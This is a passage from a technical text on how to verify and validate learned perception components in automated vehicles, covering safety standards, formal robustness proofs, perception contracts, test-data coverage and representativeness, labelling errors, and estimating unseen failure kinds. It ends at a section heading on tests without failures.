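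| Requirement | Quantity measured | Verification data | Check on the whole vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection in 95% of frames | Share of frames within 80 metres of a sign in which the detector reports it, and the longest run of misses for each sign | Drives past stop signs, with the distance recorded for every frame | Stopping at signs on a test track |
| False signs in under 1% of frames | Share of frames without a stop sign on the planned path in which the detector reports one | Drives past trees, advertising boards and signs for other roads | Simulated traffic behind a car that brakes for nothing |
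| Position within 1.2 metres | Distance between the reported and the true position | Drives past signs whose positions surveyors have measured | Passing a motorway exit that has its own stop sign |

Testers can use the same drives to validate the detection and position requirements, as long as they calculate a separate quantity for each. The results are not fully independent, because an error in the surveyed positions could affect both. The detection requirement is also ambiguous. The detector must find each sign "in its correct location", so testers have to decide whether a sign reported two metres from its true position counts as a miss.

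### What AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800 require

AMLAS divides the work of building a safety case into six stages:

1. Scoping: engineers decide which of the system's safety requirements apply to the learned component.
2. Safety requirements: they translate these into requirements for the model and check the translation.
3. Data management: they specify, collect and check the data.
4. Model learning: developers train candidate models and choose one using their own test data.
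5. Model verification: testers check the chosen model on inputs that played no part in its development.
6. Model deployment: engineers install the model in the system and test the two together.

Each stage produces part of the safety argument, and a failure in one can send the team back to another. For instance, if verification shows that the detector fails in heavy rain, the team may need to add training images or change the requirement.

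For the verification stage, Hawkins and colleagues require at least one activity for every safety requirement, which rules out the empty column in the draft matrix. The evidence must cover the conditions named in the requirements, including relevant combinations such as fog with a partly hidden sign. A log must explain why testers ran each test and how they hid the test data from the developers. If they use a formal proof, they must also justify how they translated the requirement into mathematics.

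At deployment, engineers must test the system in defined operational scenarios and show that any simulator they use represents the real environment well enough. They must predict the component's errors and design the system to stay acceptably safe when they occur. They must also monitor whether the assumptions behind the earlier evidence still hold. For example, a car whose pedestrian detector is only meant for daylight must measure the light and return control to the driver when it gets too dark.

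The 2025 revision by Paterson and colleagues adds a check of the computer the model will run on. In their example, the car needs a lighter software library that stores the network's weights with fewer digits. The rounded network can perform worse than the original, so engineers rerun the verification activities on the car's own hardware. Otherwise, they would have tested a slightly different component from the one in the car.

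ISO/PAS 8800, the automotive standard for AI safety, imposes similar duties. As Hawkins summarises them, developers must show that the AI system meets its safety requirements and provide confidence that it has no unintended functionality. They must test components separately where possible, and again as they assemble them into the full system. Every test case for a component needs a pass/fail criterion. To validate the system, developers must confirm that it still meets its safety requirements inside the vehicle. Passing this validation does not by itself show that the requirements were strict enough. AMLAS assumes that the safety requirements given to the component are correct, and leaves checking them to the safety process for the whole system.

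ISO/PAS 8800 refers developers to ISO 26262 for methods of choosing test cases. One method is to test boundary values, such as a sign exactly 80 metres away. Another is to form equivalence classes, which are groups of inputs that the software should treat alike, so a few tests can stand for the whole group. The second method is risky for learned components. A tester could reasonably put a pedestrian in black clothes and one in black clothes with reflective strips in the same class, but the Mazda in the night-time braking tests slowed for the first and not for the second.

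Neither document sets a general rule for how much evidence is enough. AMLAS calls for "sufficient" evidence and ISO/PAS 8800 for test cases that "adequately" verify the requirements, so developers have to justify the amount themselves.

### Separating testers from developers

The main separation is between the people who develop the model and those who verify it. Hawkins and colleagues want the degree of separation to depend on how critical the model is. Separate data may be enough for some models, while others may need verification engineers from a different team or organisation. Developers who can see the verification images may improve the detector's performance on those images without improving it on others.

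Guidance from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC, 2022), a professional network, uses the same division. The development team uses training data and test data, while verification data are used for assurance independent of that team. The definition allows verification data to overlap with the other sets, but any overlap weakens the evidence, since a model may do well on an image only because it was trained on it.

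Test data can also become less independent with reuse. Suppose a detector fails verification, the developers retrain it, and the testers use the same images again. After ten rounds, the team has in effect chosen a model based on its score on those images, even if no developer has seen them, so the testers need new ones.

Separate teams can still miss the same failures. If both collect all their images in Germany, neither will find out how the detector handles a British sign.

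### Links that a computer can check

Teams often keep the links between requirements and tests by hand, and these go out of date when someone changes a threshold or deletes a test. Arief, Khatim and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications*, present VNVSPEC, an open-source program that stores the links as data. It has three levels. For the stop-sign detector, they could look like this:

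- What the user needs: the car shall stop at stop signs.
- A requirement with a metric and a threshold: the detector shall report the sign in at least 95% of frames within 80 metres.
- Evidence: the result of a test, analysis or proof, with a date, the measured value and a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive.

Engineers write the link between the first two levels themselves. VNVSPEC can create links to tests by searching the project's files for the requirement's identifier, and it can import results from common testing tools. By default, the overall verdict is a pass only if every piece of evidence is a pass. If a requirement calls for a test and has none, as in the empty column of the draft matrix, the software adds an inconclusive result, which prevents an overall pass.

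VNVSPEC cannot detect a misleading metric. If a test of mAP carries the identifier of the position requirement, VNVSPEC accepts the link because it doesn't compare their meanings. It also checks the wording of requirements only against fixed patterns. Arief and colleagues tested these checks by inserting defects into 36 requirements. The software detected every removal of acceptance criteria, but never detected an added second "shall" clause, which turns one requirement into two.

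Two other limitations could lead to false confidence. VNVSPEC's connectors for models built with the PyTorch and HuggingFace libraries record a pass by default without comparing the model's results with the acceptance criteria, so a team has to supply that comparison itself. Evidence also never expires. A team can rerun software tests after every change but not track tests, so last year's track-test pass can remain in the record after the team has retrained the detector.

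Arief and colleagues have applied VNVSPEC to its own 36 requirements and to artificial specifications with up to 10,000. They report no use by an independent team. The tool is good for finding missing evidence, but a person still has to judge whether the evidence fits the requirement.

### Checking every possible input

For some small networks, engineers can check every input instead of a sample. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) does this for simplified versions of a system that tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft. The correct advice for each situation is known from a large table calculated in advance. The full system's table is too big for current aircraft computers, so the researchers use neural networks to compress it.

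They train the networks on the entire table and then run them on every entry. Whenever a network outputs the wrong advice, they store the correct advice in a smaller lookup table, the "safety net". In flight, the system checks the safety net first and uses the network only if it finds no entry there.

The part that recommends turns has 40 networks. Each takes the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing and its relative heading as inputs. With 32 values for the distance and 41 for each angle, there are 32 × 41 × 41 = 53,792 input combinations per network. The part that recommends climbing or descending has nine networks, each with four inputs and 4,053,465 combinations. That makes about 38.6 million checks. On average, the turn networks were right for 99.65% of combinations and the climb and descent networks for 97.77%, and the lookup tables correct the rest.

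Training and testing on the same data, normally a serious mistake, is legitimate here because the table contains every input the networks will ever receive. The system rounds each real situation to the nearest entry before it looks up the advice.

This rounding limits the guarantee. If the 41 bearings are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can shift an aircraft's bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. The advice is certain to match the table for the rounded situation, but it may not be the best for the real one. Christensen and colleagues leave a proof for situations between the table's entries to future work.

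Nobody can check a camera-based detector in this way. A colour image of only 30 by 30 pixels has 2,700 colour values, each with 256 levels, which gives about 10⁶⁵⁰² possible images. Even if each value could only be fully on or fully off, there would be about 10⁸¹³. There is also no table of correct answers to compare the detector with, because such a table would make training a detector unnecessary.

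### Proofs about small changes to an image

A formal proof can cover an enormous set of inputs without running the network on each one. The most common kind for image networks concerns local robustness. It starts from one image x₀ and a limit ε on how much each colour value may change. The network h is locally robust at x₀ if

h(x) = h(x₀) for every image x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i

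This means that no combination of changes within the limit alters the network's answer. The answer is therefore stable, but not necessarily correct. If the network mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, a proof can show that it makes the same mistake for every version of the image altered within the limit.

The basic method calculates a range for each neuron. Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, a and b, and outputs "stop sign" whenever 3a − 2b is greater than −0.5. In the original image, both inputs are 0.5, and each may change by up to 0.1. The smallest possible value of 3a − 2b is then 0, when a = 0.4 and b = 0.6, which is above −0.5. This single calculation shows that the network outputs "stop sign" for all of the infinitely many permitted inputs.

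In larger networks, the calculated ranges can be wider than the true ones. If two neurons both compute the value a and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0. A program that tracks only each neuron's range, 0.4 to 0.6, would calculate a range of −0.2 to 0.2 for the result. Better verifiers track such relations and split difficult problems into smaller ones, but this takes time.

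A verifier can therefore end with a proof, a counterexample or no answer. Arief and colleagues recommend recording the last as inconclusive. In their example, a network has to give every blurred medical image a blur score above 0.35, even after small changes to the image. If the verifier can only guarantee a score above 0.30, the true minimum might still be 0.40. A verdict of fail would require an actual blurred image that scores 0.35 or lower.

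*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the tasks set for current verifiers. One set uses traffic-sign classifiers with images between 30 and 64 pixels square. Another uses a version of the YOLO object detector with a much smaller core network and images of 52 by 52 pixels, or 8,112 colour values. A high-definition frame has almost 770 times as many. The YOLO tasks require that at least one box still identify the object after changes to the image. Proving this would support the detection requirement for stop signs, but not the requirement on false signs, because the network could still report any number of extra objects.

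Some tasks involve much larger networks, including one with 138 million weights that takes 150,528 colour values as input, but certain tasks allow only a single pixel to change. Network size is therefore a poor guide to what a verifier can prove unless the permitted changes are also known.

Proving robustness can be difficult even for small images and networks trained to be robust. One such network classified 85% of 32 by 32 pixel images correctly. When each colour value could change by up to 2 steps out of 255, a leading verifier could certify the correct answer for 60% of the images. For another 14%, it had reached no result after 1,000 seconds. A network of the same design, trained for changes of up to 8 steps, classified only 58% of the unchanged images correctly. Making a network more robust to small changes can therefore lower its accuracy, which a safety requirement also demands.

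The permitted changes also have little to do with driving. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a proof for small changes in pixel values is little evidence of how the network will perform in rain, which can alter some parts of an image greatly and others hardly at all. Researchers can describe more realistic changes mathematically, but the proofs often cover only a tiny range of them. In one set of competition tasks, the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

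Verifiers are programs, so they can contain errors. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a correct one, and it includes problems with known answers to expose faulty tools. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while a car's computer rounds its results. If engineers store the weights with fewer digits for deployment, they have to repeat the proof, because the original proof doesn't cover the changed network.

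Local robustness proofs are most useful for requirements about small changes, such as sensor noise within a known limit. For the three stop-sign requirements, they can supplement but not replace tests on verification data.

### Perception contracts

Another approach is to work out how wrong the network's output can be before the vehicle becomes unsafe, without analysing the network itself. A perception contract limits the output for each true state. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) defines such a contract by two conditions. Let R be a set of safe states that the vehicle should never leave, and M(x) the set of outputs that the contract allows when the true state is x.

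- Conformance: for every state x in R and every environment the contract covers, the perception component's output lies in M(x).
- Correctness: for every state x in R and every output in M(x), the vehicle's next state is also in R.

If both hold, a vehicle that starts in R stays there.

Suppose a car travels at 72 km/h and needs 50 metres to stop. It brakes as soon as the reported distance to a stop sign is 60 metres or less, and the contract allows an error of up to 10%. Once the sign is 54.5 metres away, the highest permitted report is 60 metres, so the next frame must trigger braking. At ten frames a second, the car travels at most 2 metres before that frame, which leaves it at least 52.5 metres to stop. If fog raised the error to 25%, the car might not brake until it was 48 metres from the sign, and the proof would fail.

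This calculation assumes that the detector always reports the sign. The stop-sign requirement allows misses in 5% of frames, but a contract of this form cannot express percentages, because it either allows an output or forbids it. If the contract allows "no sign" as an output at every distance, the car may never brake. The engineers would have to limit the number of consecutive misses and give the car a memory of earlier detections.

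Engineers can prove correctness from the equations for the car's motion and its control software. Conformance is harder to establish because it is a claim about the real detector in every environment the contract covers. In practice, researchers check conformance on data, so the overall guarantee is only as reliable as those data.

Miao and colleagues used the idea to correct a simulated cruise control system while it was driving. From each output of the perception component, their method estimates the set of true situations that could have produced it, and the car responds to the most dangerous one. They tested this on different roads and in different weather, in 45 scenarios where the original system had been unsafe. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of them and made the journeys 2.8% longer on average.

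They attribute the 12 remaining failures to poor conformance. The sets of possible situations they had learned from data did not always include the true situation. To rely on a perception contract, developers therefore still need test data from the weather, lighting and roads it covers, with the true state recorded for each frame.

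## Choosing test data that represent the operating conditions

Most evidence about a detector comes from images, so it depends on which images the testers chose. They start from the operational design domain, which is often too vague to collect data for. In *Tests and Audit Requirements*, Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues give the example of an automated shuttle from PRISSMA, a French project on automated transport. The shuttle has to handle urban roads and all kinds of moving object, by day and night and in all weather. To make "all weather" specific enough to collect images for, testers split it into factors, such as rain, fog and light, and divide each factor into ranges. Fog, for instance, might be divided into visibility below 50 metres, from 50 to 200 metres and above 200 metres.

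Car engineers often choose test data with the classification tree method, which divides the whole domain into factors and each factor into values. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that driving domains are too complex for a tree and describes them with probabilities instead. In *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes* (2025), Schäfer and Cichon divide the domain into small sections, each with its own narrow list of conditions and test cases. Plain cubes of various sizes represent the obstacles, and each test results in a crash or a safe stop. A cube's size is easy to vary step by step, but a detector trained on people may respond differently to a cube and a child of the same height.

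### Data requirements

The next step is to write down what the data must contain. Gauerhof and colleagues did this for their pedestrian detector, designed for use at British crossings in daylight. They grouped the requirements under four properties and checked them against JAAD, a public set of videos recorded from cars in North America and Eastern Europe.

| Property | Example of a requirement | What the check found |
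|---|---|---|
| Relevant | The crossings are of types found on British roads | No British recordings, and no pelican crossings, where pedestrians press a button to stop the traffic |
| Complete | The data include a sufficient range of weather, pedestrians and distances | No fog and nobody running; most pedestrians are much closer than 50 metres |
| Accurate | Every pedestrian has a label, and no box is more than 10% too large in any dimension | Little information on how anyone checked the boxes |
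| Balanced | Each class and feature has a comparable number of examples | No control over the numbers in a public data set |

The lack of distant pedestrians affects the test result most, because the detector has to work at 50 metres. Gauerhof and colleagues measured an average miss rate of 47% for fully visible pedestrians between 50 and 75 pixels tall, but only 7% for those between 200 and 400 pixels. A test set of mostly nearby pedestrians therefore gives a miss rate much lower than the detector's actual rate at the distance where the car must decide to brake.

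Several of the completeness requirements ask for a "sufficient range" without defining it, so two testers could disagree about whether a data set meets them. A requirement such as "at least 300 encounters with pedestrians 40 to 60 metres away in fog" would prevent that disagreement. The team has to derive the number from the failure rate it wants to demonstrate, which is the subject of the next section.

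### Combinations of conditions

A detector may work in fog by day and on clear nights but fail in fog at night. Suppose testers distinguish five kinds of weather, three lighting conditions, four distances, six types of clothing, five poses and three degrees of occlusion (how much of the person is hidden). That makes 5,400 combinations, and many more if they add factors such as road type or dirt on the camera.

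Combinatorial testing reduces this number by covering every combination of two values instead of every combination of all six. With two kinds of weather, two of light and two of pedestrian, four tests are enough:

| Test | Weather | Light | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | Day | Adult |
| 2 | Clear | Night | Child |
| 3 | Fog | Day | Child |
| 4 | Fog | Night | Adult |

Any two values from different columns appear together in some row. This takes at least four tests, because there are four combinations of weather and light and each test contains only one. In general, covering all pairs takes at least as many tests as there are combinations of values of the two factors with the most values. In the larger example, these factors are clothing and pose, so the lower bound is 6 × 5 = 30 tests instead of 5,400. Some cases need more tests than the lower bound. With four factors of two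 values each, the bound is four, but the smallest set that covers all pairs has five tests.

The table also shows the weakness of the method, since no test has a child in fog at night. Testers can cover all combinations of three values instead, but they then need at least 150 tests, the product of the numbers of values in the three largest factors (6 × 5 × 5). In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) use a measure called k-projection coverage to check which combinations of k factors a data set contains. They also use it to find what to add, but some of the results are impractical, such as a sunny scene with snow and a rainbow, so they filter them by how likely they are to occur and how hard they are to record.

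Full coverage also depends on how testers divide each factor into values. If they have only two values for clothing, "dark" and "light", they can cover every pair of values without testing reflective strips. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites earlier work that found no systematic way to decide what coverage is meaningful in combinatorial testing. One test per pair can reveal a failure, but it provides very little evidence of how often the detector fails under those conditions.

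### Does the mix match real use?

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects test data to be both complete and representative. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) explain the difference in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*. Data are complete if they contain the required combinations of conditions, for which EASA anticipates pairwise coverage in its guidance, and representative if they contain the conditions in the proportions prescribed for the operational design domain.

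To check proportions, engineers divide each factor into bins and compare the share of the data in each bin with a target share. One measure of the difference is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x)), summed over all bins x

P is the target share and Q is the share in the data. Another measure is Cramér's V, which here equals the square root of the sum of (Q − P)²/P. Both measures are zero if the data match the target exactly. Stefani and colleagues propose verdicts from "excellent" to "fail" for different values of each measure, but these verdicts are guidance, not limits set by EASA.

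The two measures can disagree even in simple cases. Suppose 20% of driving takes place at night, but only 5% of the test images show night driving. The divergence is 0.14, which counts as "good", while Cramér's V is 0.375, which counts as "poor". A tester who reported only the divergence could call the data representative even though they contain only a quarter of the night images they should.

Stefani and colleagues applied both measures to earlier simulations of two aircraft collision avoidance systems, each with 1.97 million rows of data. These are some of their results:

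| Input | Bins with data | Divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | 90% | 1.04 (fail) | 0.17 (good) |
| Own rate of climb or descent | 64% | 1.55 (fail) | 0.24 (moderate) |
| Bearing of the other aircraft | 99% | 1.12 (fail) | 0.28 (moderate) |
| Relative heading | 95% | 1.16 (fail) | 0.56 (fail) |
| Time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.001 (excellent) |

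The altitude data cover 90% of the bins, but most of the data lie within 500 feet of zero, while the target is spread across 2,800 feet on either side. Counting filled bins would not have revealed this mismatch. But the targets are assumptions based on expert knowledge, and the simulations were not run to match them, so a "fail" may mean that either the data or the assumed target is wrong.

The divergence also depends on how engineers treat empty bins, which would otherwise make it infinite. Stefani and colleagues give each empty bin a share of one in a million. An empty bin that should hold 1% of the data adds about 0.09 to the divergence. With a share of one in a billion, it would add 0.16. Stefani and colleagues also tried the chi-squared test, a standard test of whether data fit a distribution, but the data had so many rows that the test rejected even the time data, which fit almost perfectly.

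They check each input separately, so the data could still contain the right amounts of fog and darkness but no fog at night. They test for missing combinations afterwards, because data added to correct the proportions also change which combinations are present. Adding rare combinations also makes the data less representative, so each time a team corrects one property, it can undo its work on the other.

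### Estimating rates and finding faults

This conflict arises because test data serve two purposes. To estimate how often the detector fails in use, testers need each condition to appear in the data in the same proportion as in operation. To find faults, they need many difficult cases, most of which are rare. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an article from the Norwegian assurance company DNV, points out that random testing can use nearly its whole budget on safe cases. Sahu and Carlan instead call a test data set good if it exposes defects, so they expect the detector's score to fall when they add images. Such a score is useful to developers, but it doesn't estimate performance on the road.

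Reweighting lets one data set serve both purposes. Testers measure the miss rate separately in each condition and then weight it by how common that condition is in use:

overall miss rate = Σ (share of encounters in the condition × miss rate in the condition)

Suppose 5% of encounters with pedestrians happen in fog, and a detector misses 0.4% of pedestrians in clear weather and 4% in fog. Among 1,000 encounters sampled as they occur, about 50 would be in fog, with only about two misses. If the testers instead record 500 encounters in each condition, they can expect two misses in clear weather and 20 in fog. The raw miss rate of 22 in 1,000, or 2.2%, is too high because fog is overrepresented. Weighting each condition by its share of real encounters gives the correct overall rate, 0.95 × 0.4% + 0.05 × 4% = 0.58%. The testers learn much more about fog this way, but their estimate of the overall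 rate is slightly less precise.

The calculation requires a reliable figure for the share of encounters that occur in fog, which has to come from weather records or ordinary driving, not from the test set. The encounters tested in each condition must also be typical of that condition. If the testers picked the hardest foggy scenes, 4% is too high for fog in general, and they can't correct it by reweighting unless they know how unusual those scenes are. Reweighting also can't make up for a condition with no data.

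Patel and Jung note that if the detector meets its limit in every condition separately, it also meets the limit for any mix of conditions, so the weights no longer matter. This holds as long as each frame belongs to exactly one condition and the recordings within each condition resemble real use. Frames can be divided this way into clear weather and rain, but not into near and far, because one frame can contain both near and distant cars.

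### Errors in the test set

Labelling errors can hide many of a detector's misses, because annotators tend to overlook the same pedestrians as the detector. Suppose the images contain 1,000 pedestrians and the annotators overlook 20, most of them half hidden. The detector misses 15 of those 20 and 10 of the other 980. Its true miss rate is 2.5%, but the measured rate is 10 out of 980, or 1.0%. A second annotator who looks for the same cues may overlook the same people. Lidar recordings can help, and so can earlier and later frames, where a person hidden in one frame may be visible.

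Missing labels can also make a detector look worse than it is. In one of Patel and Jung's tests on the public KITTI data, 1,536 accepted detections that overlapped labelled cars barely or not at all counted as wrong. Some may be real cars without labels, but nobody counted how many. Loose label boxes also lower the measured overlap. If a label is 10% too large in both dimensions, as Gauerhof and colleagues permit, a perfectly tight detection has an overlap of only 0.83.

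Near-duplicates can also make scores misleading. If a team splits a video's frames at random, one frame can end up in the training data and the next in the test data. ISO/PAS 8800 lists this as a lack of independence. In nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings, consecutive labelled frames are half a second apart and show the same objects from almost the same position.

The problem can also arise when testers tune a setting on one part of the data and test it on another. Patel and Jung compared two ways of splitting the nuScenes frames. When they split individual frames at random, none of 112 tuned settings demonstrably exceeded its limit on the test part under the same conditions. When they kept each recording whole, 5 of 113 did. Their method allows for this many by chance, so the difference is only weak evidence that the split matters. Keeping recordings whole is safer but may not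 be enough, because several recordings can come from the same car on the same day. Gauerhof and colleagues report that their images came from only five locations, and most of the videos from one. A detector tested on such data may mainly have learned what that place looks like.

Synthetic images can fill gaps that are difficult or dangerous to record. Gauerhof and colleagues suggest using a neural network to change the weather in existing pictures and covering parts of pedestrians with artificial masks. But they consider new recordings better for British crossings, because synthetic images would have to be very close to real ones. One way to check how close they are is to compare miss rates on real and synthetic images of the same condition. If the detector misses twice as many pedestrians in real rain as in synthetic rain, there is little reason to trust its results in synthetic fog. Similar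 miss rates in rain are encouraging, but they don't prove that the fog is realistic. The section after next discusses the same problem in full simulators.

Reusing a test set makes it more likely that an inadequate detector will pass by luck. Suppose a detector must find 96% of pedestrians but actually finds 95%. On 1,000 independent encounters, it has about an 8% chance of passing. If a team tries ten equally good versions and their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is about 57%. Retrained versions of one detector usually share many errors, which lowers this figure. Testing the successful version once more on new images brings the chance of a lucky pass back to about 8%. The team should still record how many attempts it made, because ten attempts on ten new data sets would provide just as many chances to pass by luck.

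### Neuron coverage

Increasing neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that the test images activate, can make tests worse, although the researchers who proposed the measure hoped it would improve them. In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues examined this in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They modified algorithms that alter images until a network gets them wrong, so that the algorithms also tried to activate more neurons. With higher coverage, the tests exposed fewer defects, and the images looked less natural and led the network towards a narrower range of answers. A likely reason is that a neuron counts as covered whether it responds to a pedestrian or a lamp post, whereas the network's answer depends on the combined activity of many neurons.

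Some later work uses neurons in a more limited role. Sahu and Carlan use patterns of neurons that are active together to find combinations of features missing from the test data, but they judge the new images by whether the detector does worse on them, not by coverage. This is more sensible, but a lower score can also mean that the new images are unrealistic. Other researchers, including Stefani and colleagues, instead measure how well the data cover the operational design domain. A safety engineer can understand a gap such as "no pedestrians in fog", while an inactive neuron usually has no obvious meaning.

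### Does a result in one condition hold in another?

Testers would need much less data if they could show that a result from clear weather also applies in rain. ISO 21448 requires developers to evaluate how the system responds to triggering conditions, which are conditions that set off a hazardous reaction. Patel and Jung's October 2026 study treated long distance and rain as potential triggering conditions.

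Patel and Jung's lidar detector combined four separately trained neural networks and kept a detection of a car only if at least three of them agreed. It then rejected detections whose uncertainty was above a threshold. One measure of uncertainty was how much the networks' boxes differed in position and size, and another was the uncertainty about whether a car was present. The target limited the share of accepted detections that were wrong, averaged over frames. Patel and Jung set limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% in advance, and added 5% and 10% to see at which limits the test could reach a conclusion.

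Each threshold was chosen in one condition and used unchanged in another. The paired conditions were near and far, clear weather and rain, and the KITTI and nuScenes data, each with its own separately trained detector. A statistical test then showed whether the detector met the limit, exceeded it, or had been tested on too little data to tell.

When Patel and Jung treated every frame as independent, 168 of 240 comparisons were conclusive. At the 1% limit, only transferring a threshold from the nuScenes detector to the KITTI detector led to a clear failure on all five random divisions of the data. Some thresholds also failed after a change of distance, but not on every division. In rain, failures appeared only at the looser limits. Thresholds that met the 1% limit after a transfer accepted at most 29% of the correct detections, so they want a second target that limits missed objects.

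They also looked for a simpler warning sign. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) measures how well an uncertainty measure separates correct from wrong detections, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. For three of the changes that led to failures, they report:

| Change | Share of wrong detections before the threshold | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | 34% to 76% | 0.915 to 0.845 |
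| Near to far, nuScenes | 19% to 51% | 0.729 to 0.655 |
| Clear weather to rain, nuScenes | 33% to 42% | 0.844 to 0.856 |

In rain, the share of wrong detections that passed a threshold chosen for the 10% limit rose from 9% to 17%. A team that checked only AUROC would have missed this, because AUROC went up slightly.

Frames from one recording are related, so the frame-by-frame results overstate the evidence. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings, only 5 of 240 comparisons were conclusive, all of them at the 10% limit. To show that a threshold meets the 1% limit, they would need at least 299 independent recordings per condition to choose the threshold and another 368 to test it. The nuScenes validation data contain 150 recordings, 24 of them made in daylight and rain.

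The study therefore does not settle whether performance carries over from clear weather to rain. The rainy recordings also came from other places with different traffic, so rain may not have caused the additional errors. The detectors were not very strong either, finding only 40% of the labelled cars on nuScenes. But the method is useful for planning, because a team can calculate the minimum number of recordings before it sends out any cars. Patel and Jung advise treating an inconclusive condition as unverified.

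### Conditions that nobody listed

All of this applies only to conditions that someone has thought of. ISO 21448 divides scenarios into four groups by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers can test known hazardous scenarios directly and improve the system until the risk is acceptable. They can't list unknown hazardous scenarios in advance, but they can look for them through long drives, randomised simulations or reports from cars already in use.

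Testers can look for gaps by comparing recorded driving with the list of scenarios. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two coverage measures by de Gelder and colleagues: how much of the operational design domain the recorded scenarios cover, and how much of the recorded driving fits the list of scenario categories. If 3% of the driving fits no category, the list is incomplete, even if the testers have covered every item on it.

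Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, argues that driving more miles and fixing each problem may never be enough. In slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compares two imaginary worlds in which a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles:

| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Average distance between surprises of the same kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
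| Kinds seen in a billion test miles | Practically all, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Distance between surprises after fixing every kind seen | No surprises left, with luck | 1.01 million miles |

In both worlds, the car meets about 1,000 surprises during the test. In the first, the developers can fix almost everything. In the second, nearly every surprise is new, so about a thousand fixes after a billion miles of testing improve safety by only 1%. Statisticians call a distribution with so many rare events heavy-tailed.

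Many surprises can arise from ordinary objects. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman gives the example of a person with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If the sign is a construction worker's portable one, the car should wait until the worker turns it round. A test set with plenty of pedestrians, poles and stop signs could still lack one of these situations.

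Koopman's numbers illustrate the argument but are not evidence of which world resembles real roads, and the slides have a question mark after "heavy tail distribution". The later article does not settle the question, because it defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data and treats every mistake without an equipment defect as proof of an edge case. Edge cases then cause all such mistakes by definition, however many kinds of edge case there are.

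Testers can get evidence from their own records by counting how many kinds of event they have seen exactly once. According to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022), this idea goes back to the work of I. J. Good and Alan Turing on the Enigma cipher in the Second World War. The Good-Turing estimate is

probability that the next event is of a new kind ≈ f₁ / n

where n is the number of events so far and f₁ the number of kinds seen once. Suppose testers have recorded 10,000 encounters and 12 kinds of encounter appear only once. The estimate is 12/10,000, so 0.12% of further encounters, or one in 833, should be of a new kind.

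If we remove one of the 10,000 recorded encounters at random, the probability that its kind is missing from the remaining 9,999 is 12 in 10,000, because only 12 encounters were of a kind seen once. The next encounter on the road is compared with 10,000 encounters instead of 9,999, so the probability that its kind is new is about the same.

The estimate also differs between Koopman's two worlds. After a billion miles in the first, every kind of surprise the testers had seen would almost certainly have occurred more than once, so the estimate would be zero. In the second, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would be the only one of their kind so far, so the estimate would be that 99% of future surprises will be of a new kind. A team that logs its surprises carefully can therefore check whether fixing them one by one is likely to work.

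The estimate assumes that encounters are independent, which they are not if a car records 40 costumes while passing one carnival procession. It also assumes that future driving will resemble past driving, so it doesn't cover a new city or a new type of scooter. Finally, it assumes that someone notices each new kind, which is difficult if the detector missed it and nobody checked the recording.

How finely testers divide encounters into kinds also matters. If they treat every umbrella colour as a separate kind, many more kinds will be seen only once than if they treat "pedestrian with umbrella" as a single kind. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) demonstrate this in *Blind-Spot Mass* with data from wearable motion sensors. They sorted 1,533 short recordings into 14 activities, then divided the activities into 78 kinds by the tilt of the sensor and the intensity of movement. The share of recordings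 in kinds with few examples rose, though the data were the same.

Pal and colleagues divided other motion data even more finely and found about 95% of the data in kinds with fewer than five examples. They found the same share among 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis, and concluded that the problem is general. The matching shares are weak evidence for this, because Pal and colleagues chose how finely to divide the data. They also calculated the shares from observed frequencies, which give unseen kinds a probability of zero, so the shares are not Good-Turing estimates.

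Even if the assumptions hold, a small estimate can be quite uncertain. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the Good-Turing estimate has a worst-case mean squared error of about 0.62/n. For 10,000 encounters, that is a typical error of 0.8 percentage points, more than six times the estimate of 0.12%. The error is probably much smaller when only 12 kinds appear once, but a safety claim would need an upper limit, not just the estimate.

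The estimate also counts harmless new kinds together with dangerous ones. A pedestrian in an unfamiliar hat is a new kind if testers classify by clothing, but the detector may have no trouble with the hat. Still, 0.12% is high compared with the failure rates a car needs. A million encounters would include about 1,200 of a new kind. If engineers tolerate one missed pedestrian per million encounters, the detector would reach that limit by missing one pedestrian in those 1,200, even if it never failed in conditions the testers had already seen.

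## How many tests a failure-rate claim needs

Suppose engineers tolerate one missed pedestrian per million encounters, and a detector misses none in 1,000 test encounters. This is weak evidence that the detector meets the limit, because a detector that misses one pedestrian in 1,000 on average would also miss none in 37% of such tests. Testers can calculate in advance how many encounters they need.

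### Tests without a failure

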